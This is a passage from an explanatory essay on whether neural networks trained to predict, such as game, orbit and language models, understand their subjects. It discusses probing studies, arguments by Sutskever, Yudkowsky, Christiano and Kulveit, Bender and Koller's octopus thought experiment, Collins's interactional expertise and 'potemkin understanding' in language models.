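In these simulations, the acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that receives only the current and previous positions must compute the acceleration in some form to predict the next position accurately. Liu and colleagues removed the other ways to make the prediction, which left the network almost no way to predict accurately without computing the force.

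The networks given more past positions also predicted better, since a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to errors in any one of them. Selecting for accuracy alone would therefore have favored the curve-fitting network over the one whose internal computation most resembled Newtonian mechanics. This result recalls Toulmin's contrast between forecasting and explaining, except that here the same kind of learner does one or the other depending on how many past positions it receives.

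Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that works with forces would cope better with situations unlike its training data. They read the force from their networks' internal numbers, but did not retrain the networks to predict forces from a few examples, as Vafa and colleagues did. Their simulations were also simpler, with the same gravitational strength in every system. We therefore don't know whether their two-position network would do any better on the retraining test.

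### Retraining the Othello network

The inductive bias probe also gives a puzzling result for Othello, where other researchers had already found an internal board. Vafa and colleagues used openings in which the same moves, played in different orders, could lead to the same board. They gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, retrained a network on 100 labelled examples, and checked how it labelled other openings. They repeated this with 100 different sets of labels.

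A network that generalizes from the board should have two properties, which they measured separately:

- *Respecting the state*: it gives the same answer to two openings that lead to the same board.
- *Distinguishing states*: its answers to two openings that lead to different boards do not consistently agree.

Both measures matter, because a network that always answered 0 would respect the state perfectly without distinguishing one state from another. Vafa and colleagues scaled the results so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They also retrained the networks, with much more data, to predict whether black or white had more discs. The table compares a transformer that had first learned to predict Othello moves with one that started from random weights.

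| Earlier training | Respects the state | Distinguishes states | Says who has more discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.708 | 0.843 | 75.4% |
| Predicting moves | 0.703 | 0.624 | 95.6% |

The trained transformer's top prediction was legal 99.9% of the time, yet it was no better than the untrained one at respecting the state and worse at distinguishing states. Vafa and colleagues take this as evidence that it doesn't generalize from the board. But the last column suggests otherwise. Learning to predict moves made the transformer much better at identifying who has more discs, which requires taking account of every change of colour.

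These results are compatible if the network represents the board but doesn't rely on it by default when learning a new rule. With 100 random labels, many rules fit the examples, and the network can learn one based on something other than the board. With a lot of data about which player has more discs, it has to learn to use the information that gives the right answer, and its earlier training makes that easier.

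Vafa and colleagues measured how well a transformer trained on Othello distinguishes between boards. Two different boards can allow exactly the same next moves. The transformer scored 0.458 at distinguishing such boards, but 0.625 at distinguishing boards with different legal moves. It seems to treat boards partly according to their legal next moves, which its training rewarded it for getting right. Differences between boards with the same legal moves will matter later in the game, but a transformer can go back over the whole list of moves on every turn, so it need not work out everything about the board in advance.

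A person who understood Othello would presumably find it natural to sort openings by the boards they lead to. But this is a demanding test of understanding, since people who know a subject well can still generalize from the wrong feature when they see a few examples with arbitrary labels. The test is better evidence of which knowledge a network readily applies to new tasks than of whether the network has that knowledge.

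### How much understanding these findings show

The philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that a network's internal workings can provide evidence of understanding, and that this understanding comes in different grades. They distinguish three:

- *Conceptual understanding*: the network has an internal feature that connects the different ways in which one thing can appear.
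- *Understanding of the state of the world*: it connects such features to represent facts, and keeps track of the facts as they change.
- *Principled understanding*: it has found a general method that connects many facts, and no longer has to store them separately.

The Othello network probably belongs in the middle grade on this scale, because it updates a representation of the board after each move and uses that representation to predict the next move. A network that learned to add numbers on a clock face is an example of the highest grade. It first memorized the answers, then developed a method that also worked for sums it had not seen.

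The orbit network lacks a principled understanding of gravity, even though it predicts planetary motion far more accurately than the Othello network would need to predict moves. Liu and colleagues' two-position network comes closer, since it calculates the gravitational force that Newton's law describes. But linear probes can't show that it has learned the law, which would also have to apply to bodies and distances that were not in its training data.

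Beckmann and Queloz also emphasize that a network can run several mechanisms side by side. One may apply a general method while others rely on shortcuts, and the network's answer combines their outputs. This fits the chess results well. Leela's network can look ahead in a sharp position and may play by pattern in a quiet one, and Balogh and Jelasity's models could represent the board correctly while something else in the network determined the move. The question of whether such a network understands chess may have no single answer, and it makes more sense to ask which mechanism is at work in a particular kind of position.

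The grades are also less demanding than some accounts of understanding. A network can meet any of them without explaining anything in words, which Hills's account requires, and it could have a general method for a narrow task but be unable to use it elsewhere. Someone who thinks understanding must carry over to new problems will give more weight to the retraining tests, while someone who only requires correct answers about changes to the board will be more impressed by the alterations to the Othello network.

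## Language models that predict what experts write

The internet holds much of what doctors, lawyers and physicists have written, and developers train language models to predict each token of this text from the tokens before it. If the chess argument also applies to text, a model that predicts their writing well enough must understand medicine, law and physics.

### The name of the murderer

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made the best-known case that prediction requires understanding. In March 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that next-token prediction might only ever match human performance. Sutskever disagreed, because he thought that to be good at predicting tokens, a model has to understand "the underlying reality" that produced them. He argued that people's thoughts, feelings and ideas shape what they write, so a model has to infer something about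 them to predict that writing. He thought that a good enough model could extrapolate from ordinary people to someone with far greater mental ability than any of them.

Sutskever gave a more vivid example that month in a public conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) summarizes the event, and a fuller transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), includes the example. He asked his audience to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together and is about to name the culprit, and the task is to predict that name. He argued that as a model gets better at predicting such words, its understanding of the text keeps increasing.

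The murderer's name is a good test because it depends on the whole plot, but a model can get it right without following the plot. With eight suspects, a blind guess is right one time in eight, and someone who knows the genre can do better by ruling out the most obvious suspect. If the novel is famous, the training data probably include reviews that reveal the ending. An examiner could avoid these problems by using an unpublished novel and then changing one clue, such as the time on a train ticket, so that a different suspect has no alibi and a model that had followed the plot would change its answer.

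### Why predicting text can be harder than writing it

Many people assume that a model trained on human writing can't become more intelligent than the people who wrote it. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, replied that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. (GPT is the name of OpenAI's series of language models.)

One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. Writing a line is easy, since you only have to choose two primes and multiply them. But to predict the primes from the product, a predictor has to factor it, and nobody knows a practical way to do that on an ordinary computer if the primes are hundreds of digits long.

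Other texts are hard to predict because the writer had information or time that the predictor lacks. Scientists write the results section of a paper after running the experiment, while a model has to predict the results without running it. An author might spend days on a passage that the model has to predict one token at a time, with a fixed amount of calculation for each. Yudkowsky also points out that an actress who plays you so well that she makes exactly your mistakes isn't necessarily as prone to error as you are.

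The chess argument concludes that an exact predictor is at least as good as the agent it predicts. These examples suggest that an exact predictor of text would have to be much better than the people it predicts. Yudkowsky also claimed that GPT models are trained on a task harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if they ended up thinking the way humans do.

One reader of the post doubted that this would help a model trained only on human chess games. The reader thought such a model would use its capacity to model the psychology of human players and would lose badly to Stockfish. Another reader pointed out that texts often report an outcome before the events that led to it. If the game records name the winner first, you could start a new record with the statement that White wins, and a good enough predictor would then supply winning moves for White. That might well improve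 the model's play, but probably by less than the reader hoped, because White often wins when Black blunders, and the model may simply predict a blunder from Black.

### From a demanding task to a capable model

A model trained to predict may lack an ability that perfect prediction requires. In Yudkowsky's example, perfectly predicting a list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors, requires factoring the products. Training would reward any progress towards factoring, but Yudkowsky says GPT obviously won't succeed with primes of any significant size.

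A model that is good at arithmetic but can't factor large numbers could also get much of the list right. It would fail to predict the first prime on each line, but once it had seen that prime, it could divide the product by it and predict every digit of the second. It would therefore get about half of the digits after the product right.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss predicting experts in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book warning about superhuman AI. One page, *Aren’t AIs just predicting the next token?*, describes a transcript in which a student asks a physics professor a question, and the professor thinks in silence before answering. To predict the answer accurately, a model has to predict those silent thoughts, including how the professor will interpret the question and apply their knowledge of physics. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that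 if an AI can predict a physicist's novel answer the first time it appears, it must be able to do novel reasoning about physics at least as well as the professor can.

This argument is convincing if the model can in fact predict the professor's answer. The answer is new, so the model can't have stored it, and the model has no copy of the professor to consult. It therefore needs something that functions as domain knowledge. Showing that it understands the subject "at least as well" as the professor would take success on many questions, since a model might follow the professor's reasoning about magnets but not about black holes. Predicting most of the words in an answer isn't enough either, because the model can still miss the ones that matter.

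Suppose the professor's answer has 200 tokens, of which 195 are ordinary and 5 express the insight. The log loss on a token, measured in *bits*, is 1 bit if the model gave that token a probability of 1/2, 2 bits if it gave it 1/4, and 10 bits if it gave it 1/1,024. An early model can improve by becoming more fluent or by learning the physics.

| Model | Each ordinary token | Each insight token | Total | Average |
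|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early model | 2 bits | 10 bits | 440 bits | 2.20 bits |
| More fluent model | 1 bit | 10 bits | 245 bits | 1.23 bits |
| Model that learned the physics | 2 bits | 1 bit | 395 bits | 1.98 bits |

The more fluent model's average loss is 44% lower than the early model's, but it is no better at predicting the insight. Its chance of producing all five insight tokens is still about one in a million billion. The model that learned the physics has a one in 32 chance, yet its average loss is only 10% lower than the early model's. Someone who compared only the average losses would wrongly conclude that the more fluent model is better at physics.

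The example also gives Sutskever some support. The professor could have phrased the same idea in many ways, so there is a limit to how well any model can predict the ordinary tokens. If that limit is 1 bit, the more fluent model can only improve by learning the physics, which would reduce its remaining loss by 18%. As a model masters the easy things, learning the hard ones therefore makes up a larger share of the improvement still possible.

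But answers like the professor's are a tiny part of the internet, and a model of limited size may reduce its total loss more by learning footballers' names than by learning to predict them. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post noted that a person who reads "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of" cares which country comes next, while training gives just as much weight to predicting "rainy" and "capital".

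To show that a model has the professor's ability, someone would have to test it on the hard words. Physicists could mark the words that the reasoning depends on in answers written after the model's training ended, then check what probability the model gave to each. As with difficult chess positions, they should choose the words without looking at the model's predictions.

Sutskever later became less impressed with what models learn. In a second interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". This doesn't contradict his 2023 claim about what it takes to predict well, because a model can predict well and still do badly on data unlike its training data.

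### Reasoning about the subject or following the writer

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky on the day the post appeared. He agreed that GPT models are predictors and could become much smarter than humans in the limit. But he thought the training task left open an important question about how a model would do its most useful thinking. It might reason about the subject itself *in order to* predict a person's words, or it might reach its conclusions *via* predicting the steps a person would write down.

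Christiano suggested a way to test whether some of a model's ability comes from copying the steps people take when they reason. A researcher would ask a model to predict how a news story will turn out, and separately ask it to predict what a person would write while thinking through the story step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, then some of the ability does come from copying those steps, which lead the model to correct conclusions for the same reasons they work for people. Christiano thought each method was better in some ways, and that copying human steps seemed the most useful way to apply models to most economically important tasks.

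A model that copies experts' steps may still understand something, because in a new problem it has to pick a step that fits, and it can't do that just by repeating one it has seen. However, experts often leave out the most important step. A grandmaster may write only that a sacrifice "obviously" wins, and a professor may think for a minute before giving a one-line answer. A model that relies on copying has no steps to copy in these cases, so it should do worst where experts explain their reasoning least.

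Christiano also doubted that the difficulty of the task means much. In his example, you play rock paper scissors and see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. To play perfectly you would have to break the encryption, which in some sense is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But if a trained model wins 33% of the time, it has done no better than random guessing, and the game's difficulty isn't interesting.

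Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, wrote a longer reply the next day. He granted that predicting internet text doesn't limit a model to human intelligence, but denied that the task is harder than being human. He argued that part of what a brain does is predict its sensory input, and that this task has no upper limit either. His example was a friend who helped analyse the data in which physicists found the Higgs boson, which required a good mental model of how enormous numbers of particle collisions would show up in the detectors.

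In Kulveit's view, people and GPT models differ in what they have to predict, how they are built and how limited their resources are. Both have to focus their effort where it reduces error the most. The simplest way to predict someone's systematic mistakes may be to imitate the process that causes them, but trying to predict their random mistakes would waste effort. He added that you can infer very little about what someone can do from what their task would ideally require, just as nobody concludes that people can predict winning lottery numbers because some people try.

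Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only that being human is not enough to solve GPT's task. A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* accepted this weaker claim but complained that the post's wording suggested the stronger one. Yudkowsky and Kulveit agree on the weaker claim. It counters the view that human text sets a ceiling on what a model can learn, but testing is still needed to find out what a real model learns below or above that ceiling.

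Some critics conclude the opposite from the training task, that a "next-token predictor" can't really think. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that this confuses the process that shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, yet a person solving a maths problem is thinking about maths. The essay cites research by the AI company Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude tracks its position in the line with numbers that lie along a twisted curve in six dimensions, and compares positions by rotating the curve. This is very different from looking up how often one word follows another.

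This is a good objection to the critics, but it also applies to anyone who infers understanding from the training task alone. If training a model to predict can produce almost any kind of mechanism, researchers have to look inside the model or test it on hard cases to find out which kind it has.

### The octopus on the cable

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means. They defined meaning as the relation between words and what speakers use them to communicate, which usually involves things outside language.

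In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it is very good at finding patterns and learns to predict one islander's replies very accurately. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in that islander's place.

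The octopus can keep up small talk. When the other islander describes a new coconut catapult and asks for comments, vague praise is enough. But then a bear attacks the islander, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't give useful advice because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

The octopus is a weaker objection to the prediction argument than it may seem, because it isn't a reliable predictor. The islander it replaced would have suggested a way to use the sticks against the bear, and the octopus fails to predict this. It fails in the same way as the sceptic's chess model, which predicts routine moves well but not the moves that decide the game. Block's lookup table would be harder for the prediction argument to answer, since it would also contain a reply about the bear.

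Bender and Koller's claim that text could never teach the octopus enough has held up less well. They tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, a model from 2019, which gave useless replies, but current models give sensible advice. The octopus overheard only two people, while these models were trained on a great deal of text about bears, so their advice may come largely from people who knew about bears. To test whether the models can do more than reuse such advice, you could describe an unfamiliar animal and an odd collection of objects, and see whether the advice changed sensibly when you took one of the objects away.

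In his conversation with Huang, Sutskever gave another answer, using colour as the example. A network trained only on text can learn, without seeing anything, that red is more like orange than like blue. He explained that information about the visible world slowly leaks into text, so a model can learn from trillions of words what would be hard to learn from a few billion. The network still doesn't know what red looks like, as Bender and Koller could reply, but by the working definition, understanding consists largely of grasping relations like these.

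In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that much of a word's meaning lies in how the concept behind it relates to other concepts. Their claim is most plausible for expert subjects such as mathematics and law, where many terms don't refer to anything you could see. It is less plausible for cooking, where a chef has to know when a sauce tastes right.

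### The sociologist who passed as a physicist

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, has done something close to what the octopus attempts. He spent decades among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, though he did no research in the field himself. In a test reported in 2006, a gravitational-wave physicist wrote a set of questions, and Collins and another physicist each answered them. Nine specialists then compared the answers. Seven couldn't tell which came from the physicist, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

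Collins calls what he had *interactional expertise*, which is fluency in the language of a field without the ability to practise it. He contrasts it with *contributory expertise*, the ability to do the work. He takes the test to show that someone can learn to discuss a technical subject and make sound judgments about it just by talking with experts for long enough. He doesn't think this is a bluff, and he ranks it above what people can learn from books or even research papers, because an outsider can't learn from papers which results the specialists take seriously.

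The test shows that a person can answer questions as a physicist would without being able to do a physicist's work. By the working definition, Collins probably understood a good deal about gravitational waves, since he could answer new questions about what a detector would register in different circumstances. But he couldn't have done a working physicist's calculations, and questions that required them would have shown that he wasn't a physicist. A model that predicts how physicists talk may likewise discuss physics well without being able to do it well.

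Being able to predict what experts write is much stronger evidence of competence in mathematics and programming than in surgery or experimental physics. A mathematician's proof is the work itself, so a model that could predict new proofs token by token could prove theorems by writing them out. A surgeon's notes only describe an operation, so predicting them doesn't make anyone a competent surgeon.

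Collins's ranking counts against models that learn from documents alone, and he has doubted that computers can acquire interactional expertise without taking part in human society. But the internet also contains a lot of informal argument among experts. A version of his test, with a model in his place, could help to settle whether learning from those arguments can replace years of conversation.

### Correct definitions and wrong examples

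Teachers usually assume that a student who explains a concept correctly can also use it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argued in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that this assumption can fail for language models. They named the problem after Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

Mancoridis and colleagues define *potemkin understanding* in terms of exams. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks every possible statement or example as valid or invalid, and call the correct one f*. People misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways, so a teacher can choose a small set of questions that nobody with a human misunderstanding would get completely right. A minimal set of this kind is a *keystone*. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with f* on every question in a keystone but disagrees with it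 somewhere else. An exam made of keystone questions is guaranteed to work for models only if the ways they can misunderstand a concept are the same as people's.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. It took a correct definition of a concept as the initial sign of understanding. Each model also had to decide whether examples fitted the concept, produce examples under certain constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem with a word that rhymed, and then recognized that its word didn't rhyme.

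The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table shows how they did at using concepts that they had defined correctly.

| Task | Wrong answers, all models | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | about 28% | about 24% | about 33% |
| Producing examples | 40% | 23% | 62% |
| Editing examples | 40% | 29% | 52% |

For classification, Mancoridis and colleagues report an overall "potemkin rate" of 0.55, which corresponds to an error rate of about 28%. They doubled the error rate for this task so that a rate of 1 would mean guessing. A second, automated method, which can only give a lower limit on how common such failures are, also found high rates. They also report signs that the models' answers about the same concept were inconsistent with one another, as with the rhyme.

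A correct definition may not be a keystone even for people. Many students can recite the definition of a Shakespearean sonnet but couldn't write one in correct metre, which is consistent with Hills's distinction between knowing and understanding. Some of the tasks also have debatable answers. The psychology examples included posts from a Reddit forum where people ask if they are overreacting, and experts had to judge which biases the posts showed. Rhyme may be a particular weakness for models, because they receive tokens rather than sounds.

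The models are also old. The newest date from around the start of 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. But the point about exams doesn't depend on the percentages. Examiners design questions to catch the mistakes people make, and a model that makes different mistakes could pass.

The gap between defining and using a concept is also to be expected if models are best at predicting common text. Textbooks and websites define a sonnet thousands of times in much the same words. No existing text contains a new sonnet that meets an unusual constraint, so the model has to work one out.

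### Training on results

The models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested had been trained to do more than predict text, which complicates using any modern system as evidence. Developers first train a model to predict text, which gives them a *base model*. They then use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

At first the scores came mostly from people's preferences. Sutskever told Huang in 2023 that the second stage teaches a model what its developers want it to be, not new knowledge. This stage could even make a model worse at exams. According to *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, a 2024 essay in The New Atlantis, GPT-4's base model scored 90% on a microeconomics test and the version trained on human feedback scored 77%, although the two did about equally well across a wide range of tests.

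Developers now also train models on results. The model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This step uses no expert text, so the model can learn a method that no expert wrote down. It can also learn to write something other than what it would predict. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a chatbot that could predict that a dirty joke ends with a swear word, but has been trained not to swear and chooses another punchline.

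The resulting systems can be very good at expert questions. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an audit of CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics problems on which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a published score of 32%. Specialists reviewed and independently solved 56 of the problems, and found that 21 were faulty. They repaired 19 and dropped two, which left 54. They attributed only five errors to the model. If all its other answers were right, it solved about 91% of the corrected problems. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the 32% covers all 70 problems and averages five attempts at each. But a large part of the model's apparent weakness evidently came from faulty questions.

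This is strong evidence of competence at physics problems, but much weaker evidence that predicting physicists produces such competence, because nobody can tell from the score how much each stage of training contributed. The base model may have already learned the physics from text, and reinforcement learning may have taught it to use that knowledge reliably. Or the model may have learned to solve such problems mostly by trial and correction, as AlphaZero learned chess without any human games.

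Researchers can separate these possibilities by giving the same problems to the base model. Yang Yue and colleagues did this in 2025 with mathematics, programming and visual problems, to test whether reinforcement learning adds to what a base model can reason out. The models trained on results did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and often solved more problems when given hundreds of attempts. This suggests that prediction had already supplied many of the methods, at least in the models they studied. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model can get some answers right by luck in hundreds of attempts, and longer training on results might add more.

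The prediction argument is about the abilities of models trained only to predict human text. A reviewer of Yudkowsky's post wrote in 2024 that these abilities had become an academic question, which is fair if you want to know what AI systems can do. The best evidence on the question would come from testing base models on new expert text and measuring how well they predict the words that express the reasoning.
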